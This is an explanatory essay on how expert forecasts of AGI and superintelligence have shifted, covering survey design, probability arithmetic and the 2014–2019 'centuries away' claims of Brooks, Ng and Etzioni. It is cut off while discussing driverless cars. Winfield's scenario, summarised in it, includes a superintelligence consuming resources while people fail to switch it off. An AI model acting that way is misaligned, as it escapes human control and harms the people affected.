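# Predictions that superintelligence was a century or more away, and how expert AGI timelines have shifted since 2020

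## What an AGI timeline is, and what "not within a century" claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. Researchers disagree about the date and about what would count as AGI. During the 2010s, several leading AI researchers said publicly that human-level or superhuman machines were a century or more away, or too distant to be worth thinking about. Expert forecasts have since moved much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Larger panels of experts still give dates around the middle of the century.

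### Different targets, different dates

Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved the word for an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skill. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 how long the step from AGI to superintelligence might take. They collected 170 responses, 29 of them from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. Assuming machines could already do most human professions as well as a typical person, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. The most cited authors gave 5% and 50%. Someone who shared their view and expected human-level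 AI in 2050 would give superintelligence only a 50% chance of arriving by 2080. A person who says superintelligence is very far off may therefore still expect AGI sooner.

Survey designers mostly avoid the term AGI and instead describe what a machine could do. Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts, the research group behind the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), kept the name but set a higher standard, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labour" (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that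 in the 2023 survey the pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation. A 2023 forecast of about 93 years was therefore near the middle of the field for full automation but near the late extreme for HLMI.

An AGI timeline also depends on what counts as AGI's arrival. The RAND Corporation study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three events: the first existence of a capable system, probably inside the company that built it; its wide deployment; and measurable effects on work and the economy. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

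The forecasters who follow AI most closely use even finer distinctions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a series of milestones. An early one is an "automated coder", which replaces a company's entire coding staff. Later milestones include the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes human AI researchers obsolete, and then an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, defined as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Forecast dates differ by milestone. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought SAR likely in 2027 but gave the AI that matches top experts only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

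### A probability for every year

An AGI timeline gives, for each year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. Few careful forecasters claim to know the exact year. On a graph, these probabilities form a curve that rises from near zero towards 100%, or towards a lower ceiling if the forecaster thinks AGI may never come. The 10% point is the year by which the forecaster sees a one in ten chance of arrival. The 50% point, or median, is the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. At the 90% point, there is still a one in ten chance that it has not.

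Müller and Bostrom asked for these three years directly, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 2040 figure is the median, across respondents, of the year each gave for a 50% chance. Quoting it alone leaves out the 53-year spread between the first and last figures. For this reason, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends that survey summaries give the 20% and 80% years, and never the median alone.

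The median also doesn't show how long the tail is. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10%, 50% and 90% points for the full automation of coding at mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085. His median was less than seven years away, but he still gave a 10% chance of a wait of about sixty years or more. The November 2026 update has replaced those dates, but forecasts of this shape are common among people with early medians, because they think either present methods will succeed soon or something is missing and the wait could be long.

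Some published medians depend on a condition that is easy to leave out when quoting them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys repeatedly. In April and May 2026, it asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

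Multiplying the two answers gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the year when the odds reach 50% into the later 2050s. This is a rough estimate because the two median answers may come from different people. The other 20% covers arrival after 2100, no arrival, and cases where the panel cannot agree.

### The century claim in numbers

Someone who says that AGI is over a hundred years away hasn't said how likely it is to arrive sooner. The claim's implications are easiest to see if AGI has the same chance, *p*, of arriving each year. The chance of *n* years without arrival is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the speaker is 90% sure that AGI won't arrive for 100 years, then (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.9, and *p* is about 0.00105, or 0.1% a year.

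The same arithmetic works from a median. If the median is *m* years away, the chance that the wait is longer than a century is 2^(−100/*m*). The 45-year and 37-year medians below are ESPAI's pooled 2016 and 2022 forecasts for HLMI, from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The 21-year median is the time from 2026 to 2047.

| Belief | Chance each year | Arrival within 30 years | No arrival within 100 years |
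| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% sure of nothing for a century | 0.1% | 3% | 90% |
| Median of 100 years | 0.7% | 19% | 50% |
| Median of 45 years | 1.5% | 37% | 21% |
| Median of 37 years | 1.9% | 43% | 15% |
| Median of 21 years | 3.2% | 63% | 4% |

The table shows how much a long median differs from "not within a century." A researcher with a 45-year median and one who is 90% sure AGI won't arrive within a century might both truthfully tell a journalist that they don't expect AGI during their careers, but the first gives AGI a yearly chance about fifteen times higher. Someone who says AGI is "a century away" may mean only that a hundred years is their best guess. If the yearly chance is constant, as the table assumes, a 100-year median implies an almost one in five chance of AGI within thirty years.

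The yearly chance of AGI should rise as funding and the number of researchers grow, and fall if a promising method stops producing progress. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey in effect assumed a rising chance. They put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, whereas a constant yearly chance that reached 50% by 2040 would not reach 90% until about 2103. Bostrom thought they gave too little probability to later dates.

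Davidson (2021), in *Report on semi-informative priors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started from something close to the constant-chance picture. Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial with an unknown chance of success, and lowered the estimate of that chance with each year of failure. The central result was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, within a range of 5% to 35%. This is a long timeline, with most of the probability after 2100. Spread evenly over the years, it comes to 0.28% a year, nearly three times the yearly chance implied by being 90% sure of a century without AGI. Only the bottom of Davidson's range implies a yearly chance that low.

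Waiting is also a poor way to find out who is right. The person who is 90% sure that AGI won't arrive within a century gives a 99% chance of ten years without it, and the person with a 45-year median gives 86%, so a decade without AGI would only slightly favour the first. AGI arriving within fifteen years would be much stronger evidence for the second, who gave it a chance of about 21%, while the first gave it less than 2%. Unless that happens, anything that changes opinion has to come from progress in AI.

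### The warnings of 2014

Much of the interest in the century claims came from an argument that began in 2014. In 2012 a deep neural network, a program of many layers that learns from examples, had won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning soon became the dominant method in speech and image recognition. Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), it became a *Times* best-seller and argued that true AI might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons.

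Celebrities also warned about AI. In August, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Entrepreneur, *Elon Musk*). In October he told an audience at MIT that it might be mankind's "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking, answering a question about the software he used to speak, said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*).

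There is no date in Hawking's sentence, or in those remarks of Musk's. Many of the researchers who answered them replied with one anyway.

### Four claims that people run together

People who dismiss worries about AI may mean that human-level AI will never exist, that it is over a century away, that it is too far off to plan for, or that it will not be dangerous. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one without accepting the others.

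"Never" is a claim about what is possible, and it once had considerable support. Müller and Bostrom published a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College on the fiftieth anniversary of AI, where 50 of 123 participants answered that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Another 50 chose "more than 50 years". In Müller and Bostrom's own survey, respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year. Only 4% did so for a 50% chance of HLMI, and 16.5% for a 90% chance. Those 16.5% did not necessarily think HLMI was impossible, because "never" fit the 90% question for anyone who saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would never come.

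Someone who says AGI is "over a century away" accepts that it is possible and makes a claim about the date. Supporting that claim takes some idea of how hard the remaining problem is, and not knowing when AGI will arrive isn't enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, made this argument in January 2015 against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had written both that nobody knows when human-level AI will come and that everyone should relax. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* uses an analogy from aviation. An observer in 1850 who knew the long history of failed flying machines had reason to doubt that one would fly within 60 years, but no reason to be confident that flight was centuries away. MIRI acknowledged that the argument applies equally to confident predictions of early dates.

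Whether AGI is too far off to plan for depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when AGI arrives. MIRI argued that learning AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI were 250 years away. The answer also depends on the chance that AGI arrives well before the median date. Someone with a 100-year median and a constant yearly chance of AGI gives it a 19% chance of arriving within 30 years. A reasonable argument for waiting is that work done before anyone knows what the machines will look like may be wasted. But that argument is about how useful early research is, and someone could accept it with a median of 30 years or reject it with a median of 150.

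The claim that AI will not be dangerous is separate from any claim about when it will arrive. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Bostrom's book, argued that a computer has no consciousness and so cannot have real malice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, instead saw the danger in a system that is very good at making decisions but has an objective that leaves out something people care about. If Russell is right, the problem exists whether such a system arrives in 2030 or 2230.

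People held these views in most combinations. Bostrom, whose book set off the argument, expected a longer wait than the experts in the survey did. He thought the chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, "or even 2100", was higher than 10%. Grace and colleagues found that the researchers who answered ESPAI in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and that 68% of them thought good outcomes were more likely than bad.

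## Researchers who said it was a century or more away

Between 2014 and 2019, Rodney Brooks, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, all prominent AI researchers, said publicly that some form of AI was hundreds of years away. Ng and Etzioni were talking about AI that turns evil. Brooks was too at first, but he later became the only one of the three to put such a date on AGI itself.

A prediction about AI can concern ability (what a machine can do), volition (whether it has intentions of its own) or danger (whether it will harm people). Only a prediction about ability is an AGI timeline. A machine that did the work of every accountant and physicist without wanting anything would be AGI, and it could arrive centuries before an evil machine.

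### Brooks in November 2014

Brooks was then running Rethink Robotics, which made a factory robot called Baxter. His previous company, iRobot, made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The month after Musk spoke at MIT, Brooks published a post on Rethink's website complaining of a run of articles in which well-known people "in tech but not AI" speculated about malevolent machines. Motherboard reported on the post that week, and the robotics site Robohub reprinted it on 11 November as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014).

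Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about "developing malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years". He was mainly arguing that AI would lack volition. A malevolent machine would need to intend harm and understand human goals, and he thought deep learning provided neither ability. Even with spectacular luck, he expected the AI of the next 30 years to have only "the intentionality of a lizard".

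Part of the post does concern ability. Brooks wrote that to succeed, a malevolent AI would also need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outdo people's, and enough insight into humans to outwit them. All this would take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". He gave that figure for the whole list, and a machine could do the full range of intellectual work without hands or malice, so it isn't necessarily his estimate for human-level AI, though a reader could fairly infer that he thought that was centuries away too. In the same post he called the time scale for AI "a completely open question", because a review of 95 past predictions had persuaded him that everyone was guessing. MIRI based its reply to him on that admission.

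### Ng in February 2015

Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Early in 2015, a reporter from the news site Fusion asked him about warnings about AI from people like Musk and Hawking. Robohub linked to the interview on 27 February, and Splinter now hosts it as *The case against killer robots*.

Ng said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said some AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", but added "I don't know". That guess was about the danger of machines developing bad intentions. Earlier in the interview, the reporter had asked a question closer to one about ability, which was whether there would be sentient AI in 40 years. Ng answered that human-level AI would need significantly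 different algorithms and ideas, and gave no date.

He came closest to predicting when computers would gain a particular ability when he discussed creativity. He didn't think it would always be beyond them, but he said the day they managed it "might be hundreds of years from now", which doesn't rule out a much shorter wait.

Ng's comparison with Mars is about which problems are worth working on. Nobody can do much about Martian overpopulation before people live on Mars, and Ng said evil AI was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". Readers of the forum LessWrong argued over what he had dismissed, in a thread titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). One of them separated three questions: whether dangerous AI was close, whether it would turn evil as machines do in Hollywood films, and whether a highly capable AI could have goals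 that conflict with people's. This commenter thought Ng had said no to the first two but couldn't tell what he thought about the third, and the interview supports that reading.

Ng used the Mars line again, without mentioning centuries, in a Quora answer that HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*. He applied it to "evil superintelligence" and pointed out that nobody had even landed on Mars. He also wrote that researchers were all hoping for a technological breakthrough but that none of them could predict when one would come. He had told Fusion that human-level AI needed new ideas, so if nobody could predict when those would come, he had no date for human-level AI. In March 2016 he repeated the line at a conference in San Francisco, the day after Google's program had won its first game of Go against a top professional. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of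 China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him as adding that he didn't object to other people forming committees to study killer robots but didn't want to sit on one himself.

Other people have presented Ng's remarks as a prediction of when human-level AI will arrive. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) includes him in a list of such predictions. His entry, labeled "very skeptical", consists of two quotations about killer robots and AI turning evil, neither of which mentions human-level AI.

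### Etzioni in spring 2016

Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up. In an interview with GeekWire, he said that an asteroid was much more likely to wipe out life on Earth than AI was to turn evil. He called AI turning evil "just improbable and hundreds of years in the future".

This claim too is about danger and volition. Etzioni gave no date for AGI, which he described as a program that could do what his five-year-old could do. He said only that machines were "very, very far behind" at tasks such as reading a biology textbook and answering the questions in the back. He did expect AI to advance enough that driving for Uber would disappear as a job over the next 20 years. When the hosts asked whether new jobs would make up for the lost ones, he said that long-term predictions were very hard and that "nobody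 really knows", though he expressed no such doubt about AI risk over the next few hundred years.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In March 2016 AAAI, an American association of AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, members honored for significant work in the field, usually sustained over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied, and Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September.

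| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The poll is good evidence that these researchers didn't think superintelligence was close. None of the 80 fellows expected it by 2026, and only six expected it by 2041. But we can't learn much from it about how far away they thought superintelligence was, because 54 of them chose "more than 25 years", which could mean 2045 or 2400. That is also the median answer, counting "never" as the latest date, so the poll can't give a median year.

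People with different views chose that answer. Stuart Russell, who was one of them, wanted work on the risks to start early. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduces a comment from another: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

Etzioni didn't ask for probabilities either. If superintelligence has the same chance of arriving each year, as assumed earlier, a fellow with a median of 30 years would give it a 44% chance of arriving within 25 years, and a fellow with a median of 300 years would give it 6%. Both would tick "more than 25 years", though the first would have good reason to want preparations to start at once.

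### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Etzioni presented the poll as a refutation of Bostrom. According to his article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, so he was not neutral either.

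Dafoe and Russell's best point is that Etzioni asked the fellows only about a date, not about a threat, so his results can't show how many of them were worried. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the threat. By Dafoe and Russell's count, more than half of the most-cited authors who replied to that survey saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Only 29 of those authors replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people, but their answers are still some evidence of what experts feared.

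They also disputed the step from "more than 25 years" to "no threat". Etzioni had described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, which let him count 92.5% of the replies, including Russell's, as support for his view. Dafoe and Russell wrote that by the same logic, people should ignore climate change. They quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near. Two advocates of safety research had made a similar point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected HLMI later than AI scientists generally did, but they wanted the research to start anyway because they thought the work would take several decades.

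This objection is sound. The comparison with climate change is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence in 30 or 50 years, but much weaker for someone who expects it in 300, when nearly all the people and machines involved would be different. Nobody knows how the 54 fellows divided between those views, so the poll doesn't support either side here.

Dafoe and Russell also argued, correctly, that Etzioni's results were "entirely consistent" with Müller and Bostrom's. The median respondent to the earlier survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and expected superintelligence some time after that, so most people should have put superintelligence later than 2041, Etzioni's cutoff. But his results were also consistent with almost any late forecast, since a group of experts who all shared Brooks's views would have chosen the same answer. The agreement shows that Etzioni hadn't refuted the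 earlier survey, but it is almost no evidence that the survey's dates were right.

The share who answered "never" is harder to compare. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents chose it, but only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's did when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. AAAI's fellows may have been more sceptical than the earlier groups, and asking about superintelligence instead of HLMI may also have led more of them to answer "never".

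Dafoe and Russell overreach in one place, as they accuse Etzioni of doing. They suggested that his headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". Someone who picks "more than 25 years" from a list of four answers expects superintelligence eventually, which is a much weaker view than thinking nothing could prevent it.

Dafoe and Russell also recounted how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a fair warning to the 20 fellows who answered "never", but it is weak evidence about timelines. Dafoe and Russell chose the case knowing how it ended, and one case can't show how often eminent sceptics are wrong.

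Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He stood by the poll as "unique data" and didn't respond to the criticism of its design.

### Milder statements from the same years

Most of the researchers who played down the warnings didn't mention centuries. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, came closest to a long timeline. In The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, he said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. That was 55 years away, well short of a century, but read literally it rules out any earlier arrival. Even someone with a 100-year median would, assuming a constant yearly chance, give AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 55 years. Hinton probably didn't mean it so strictly. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*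 also quotes him as refusing to predict further ahead, because "I don't think we can see much beyond five years". He later moved his forecast much earlier.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, thought human-level AI was so difficult that superintelligence wasn't an issue for the foreseeable future, according to Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. This claim is about AI's abilities and doesn't include a number of years. LeCun sounds less dismissive in a LessWrong reader's summary of one of his talks. According to the summary, he agreed with Musk that important issues would come up once human-level AI was near, and thought people should already be discussing them, though not yet acting.

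Yoshua Bengio, who led a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, told Popular Science that people in his field were worried about the fear-mongering. He said that people who believed AI was dangerous "might take people like us as targets". He did not say when superintelligence might arrive.

In a 2014 article that Scientific American quotes, the engineer Alan Winfield discussed only the danger of AI. He argued that for a disaster to happen, people would have to build human-equivalent AI, and that AI would have to understand its own workings and improve itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence would then have to start consuming resources, and everyone would have to fail to switch it off. Winfield judged the risk "improbable", though "not impossible". Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect AGI within ten years.

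Two official reports took similar positions in the autumn of 2016. A White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, endorsed what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. This timeline was much shorter than Brooks's, since "at least decades" would fit an arrival in the 2040s. In the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the panel saw no imminent threat to humankind. It said nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future. The panel didn't say what would happen after that.

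### Brooks in May 2019

The only clear claim that AGI was a century or more away came from Brooks, in a blog post titled *AGI Has Been Delayed*. A short commentary on it, *AI has been delayed*, dates the post to 17 May 2019. Brooks argued that any machine with human-level intelligence must at least be able to drive a car, and he cited an expert on driverless cars who now thought they would take 30 to 50 years to spread. His title was a joke, and he told a commenter that only the perception of when AGI might arrive had been delayed.

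For a book, the writer Martin Ford asked 18 people when they expected AGI, and Brooks answered 2200. Brooks later wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the year he had been using in recent talks. He also argued that if AGI was so far away, nobody could yet say anything sensible about its possible benefits or dangers, because it would arrive in a world that nobody could predict.

Brooks gave 2300 as his answer to the question of when AGI would arrive, which is better read as a best guess than as the earliest possible date. The commentary overstates his claim by reporting it as a prediction that AGI won't occur before 2300. If 2300 was his median and the yearly chance is constant, even this forecast, the longest on this record, gives AGI about a 7% chance of arriving within 30 years and a 22% chance within a century. The argument about driverless cars supports only a weaker claim, that AGI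 will come after about 2050 or 2070.

Brooks knew that few colleagues agreed with him. In a later post, *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he wrote that in surveys he usually predicted a wait "ten or twenty times longer" than the second most pessimistic person did. The gap was much smaller in Ford's book, where the 18 answers averaged about 2099, or about 2093 without Brooks's. At least one other person must therefore have named 2093 or later, a wait of more than 70 years. Brooks's answer of 2200 was at most about two and a half times as far away, and 2300 would have been less than four times as far.

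## The reasons given for a long wait

People who expected a long wait for AGI claimed that deep learning depended on labelled data and that AI systems could only do narrow tasks. Both claims turned out to be wrong. Their warnings about robots and slow deployment have proved partly right. They also argued that basic ideas were missing, that exponential trends end, that evolution took a very long time and that past forecasts were bad. There is a lot of truth in these four points, but none of them implies a particular date. The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, did use a method that gave an estimate, and it implied a wait of centuries.

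### Missing ideas

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, distinguished work that needs "grind" from work that needs "insight". Grind takes a lot of effort and money, but managers can usually estimate how long it will take. Even video games, which need plenty of creative work, tend to come out reasonably close to the announced date. Insight requires a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, because mathematicians seldom tried to predict when anyone would prove it. AGI looked even harder to schedule than that proof, because nobody could list the ideas AGI still needed, while the Riemann hypothesis was at least a clearly stated problem.

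In his 2014 Robohub post, Brooks named some abilities that AI lacked. A deep learning system might recognise a cat, he wrote, but it couldn't explain how it knew or work out what would follow if it were wrong. He didn't think faster computers would fix this. He made a comparison with winged aircraft, which people had been building for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch like a bird. He thought the mathematics of stalling had mattered more to that success than extra computing power.

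Brooks's best argument came from the history of deep learning, which he described on EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Its main algorithm, backpropagation, adjusts the connections in a neural network to reduce the network's errors. It was fashionable in the 1980s, and then almost everyone gave up on it. A few people kept working on it, and after 2008 faster computers and two technical improvements made it work far better. Brooks said there had been perhaps a hundred similar ideas in the 1980s, and nobody could tell then that this one would succeed.

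If an idea that most researchers had abandoned could take over the field in ten years, another could do the same, which is a good argument against anyone who claims to know the date, including Brooks. MIRI had already told him in 2015 that not knowing when AGI will come is no reason to be confident that it is far off. Armstrong and Sotala similarly concluded that forecasts which depend on insight need much wider error bars, though they took the age of the Riemann hypothesis as a hint that a proof wasn't close. A proof came 14 years after they wrote, in November 2026, with the help of AI.

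Much of the progress since 2014 has come from making neural networks larger, which is closer to routine work than Brooks expected. AI also now produces some of the insights. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September 2026 that he didn't expect to be "actually needed" to prove a theorem ever again. Nobody can schedule a discovery even now, but machines that can help look for the missing ideas make a long wait less likely.

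### Labelled data

In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng wrote that almost all of deep learning's economic and social value came from supervised learning, the method that worked best at the time. It trains a program on examples that people have labelled with the right answers, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". The supply of labelled examples limits what the program can learn, and a new task usually needs a new set. This reliance on labels explained why AI had improved so quickly at recognising speech and images, for which companies had plenty of them, and was a reason to doubt that the same method would work for everything else.

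In a later interview for Stanford HAI, *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni said that using the term "machine learning" is like saying that baby penguins fish, when their parents catch the fish, chew it up and feed it to them. In the same way, he argued, people choose the problem and prepare the data, and the machine only does the "last mile" of finding statistical patterns.

Ng had already suggested a possible way to overcome the limit. He was excited about unsupervised learning, which can use much more data because the data doesn't need labels, but he gave no date for the breakthrough.

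It came within a few years. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of ordinary text. People didn't have to label the text, because the next word was the right answer. John Etchemendy, who interviewed Etzioni, pointed out that GPT-3 did surprisingly well on some standard language tests without any extra training for them. This also counted against Brooks's 2017 claim that machine learning needed special training data and a custom design for each new kind of problem. Companies still pay people to write and rate answers when they turn a language model into an assistant, but the supply of labels no longer limits AI in the way Ng described.

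Etzioni told Stanford HAI that GPT-3 couldn't understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old could, and that people had been just as excited in the 1950s about a program that proved theorems in logic. Unlike most sceptics, he also said what would change his mind. One warning sign would be a program that could set up its own learning problem, including labelling the data and deciding what to optimise. If he had to give a machine a serious Turing test, he said, he would start with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored well in 2023.

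### Performance and competence

Brooks (2017) described seven mistakes he thought people made when predicting the future of AI. MIT Technology Review ran a version of the essay as "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions". Several of the mistakes concern superintelligence or Hollywood plots, and two bear directly on timelines.

One mistake Brooks described is confusing performance with competence. If a stranger gives you clear directions in your own language, you can reasonably assume that they could also tell you how to pay for the bus. Brooks thought people were wrong to make the same kind of assumption about machines. A program in 2017 could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park", but it couldn't say what shape a Frisbee was, how far a person could throw one or whether a three-month-old could play. Anyone who judged it like a person would badly overestimate it. Brooks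 thought words like "learn" made this worse, because people use the same word for learning to use chopsticks and learning their way around a city.

On EconTalk he added that the people who worried about superintelligence had never worked in AI, so they didn't know how hard it was. In the comments, Robert Wiblin correctly named several who had, including Stuart Russell and two leaders of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. That doesn't answer the point about the Frisbee. Another listener came closer. He or she was uneasy that Brooks dismissed long-term worries because of what AI couldn't do yet, when the first mistake on Brooks's own list was underestimating technology in the long run.

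Any current chatbot can answer the Frisbee questions. Brooks also wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. By April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were forecasting the arrival of an automated coder that would replace a company's entire coding staff. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028. Brooks's description of AI as "incredibly narrow" is no longer true, though it is still a mistake to infer too much from one impressive result.

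### Exponential trends

Brooks also thought that people put too much faith in exponential growth. He said a seemingly exponential trend can fail because it reaches a physical limit, because customers stop wanting more, or because it was never exponential. His example was the storage in a $400 iPod, which doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. If the doubling had continued, the 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPod on sale that year held 128, because once a device could hold a person's whole music collection, there wasn't much demand for more.

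Brooks put AI in the third group. He thought deep learning was a single jump that had taken thirty years to prepare, and he saw no reason to expect similar jumps on a regular schedule.

Exponential trends end, but this doesn't tell you when a particular one will. Brooks's essay contains a good counterexample. In 1965 Gordon Moore had only four data points when he predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling for ten years. The doubling slowed but continued for fifty years. After five years, nobody could have told from the numbers alone that Moore's trend would last and the iPod's wouldn't.

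When Brooks wrote, there was no good measure of general AI progress to extrapolate. Forecasters now often use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. This trend could also fail in any of Brooks's three ways, but it was speeding up at the time.

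### Evolution

The argument from evolution is mostly about which abilities are difficult. Animals evolved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, but humans have had very little time to evolve abilities for mathematics or chess. The abilities that seem easiest to people may therefore be the hardest to build, as the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1980s. Hanson makes the related point that we are bad at judging how far away AI is, because our "minds feel simple to us" and we don't notice how much they contain.

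Attempts to copy biology have been slow. Brooks pointed out that scientists had known the full wiring of one small worm for about thirty years, but a project to simulate it was still less than half finished. The worm has 302 neurons, while a human brain has about 100 billion.

Engineers don't have to copy biology. Etzioni, who was sceptical about GPT-3, accepted this when he told Stanford HAI that a Boeing 747 flies without being much like a bird, and that AI might similarly reach intelligence by another route. The time evolution took isn't a guide to how long engineers will take either. If it were, AGI would be millions of years away, which nobody in this debate believes.

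The pace of evolution also gives a reason to expect a shorter wait. More than 99% of the history of life had passed before chimpanzees appeared, and human intelligence followed relatively quickly. If AI develops in the same way, it could seem well short of human level until shortly before it gets there.

The argument has been a better guide to the order in which abilities arrive. In the passage that Tabarrok quotes, Aaronson says he still unloads the dishwasher. A machine that could prove theorems but couldn't unload a dishwasher would roughly fit the argument. But if AGI means the ability to do intellectual work, such a machine wouldn't be much evidence for a long wait.

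### Robots and slow deployment

Brooks had built robots for decades, and his warnings about the physical world have held up best. His main example was the driverless car. He wrote that in 1987 a van in Germany drove itself for 20 kilometres along a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. Eight years later, an American team's minivan crossed the United States with nobody touching the wheel or pedals. Thirty years after the German drive, nobody could buy a ride in a driverless car, and he thought real deployment might take "four or five or six decades from 1987", or until between 2027 and 2047.

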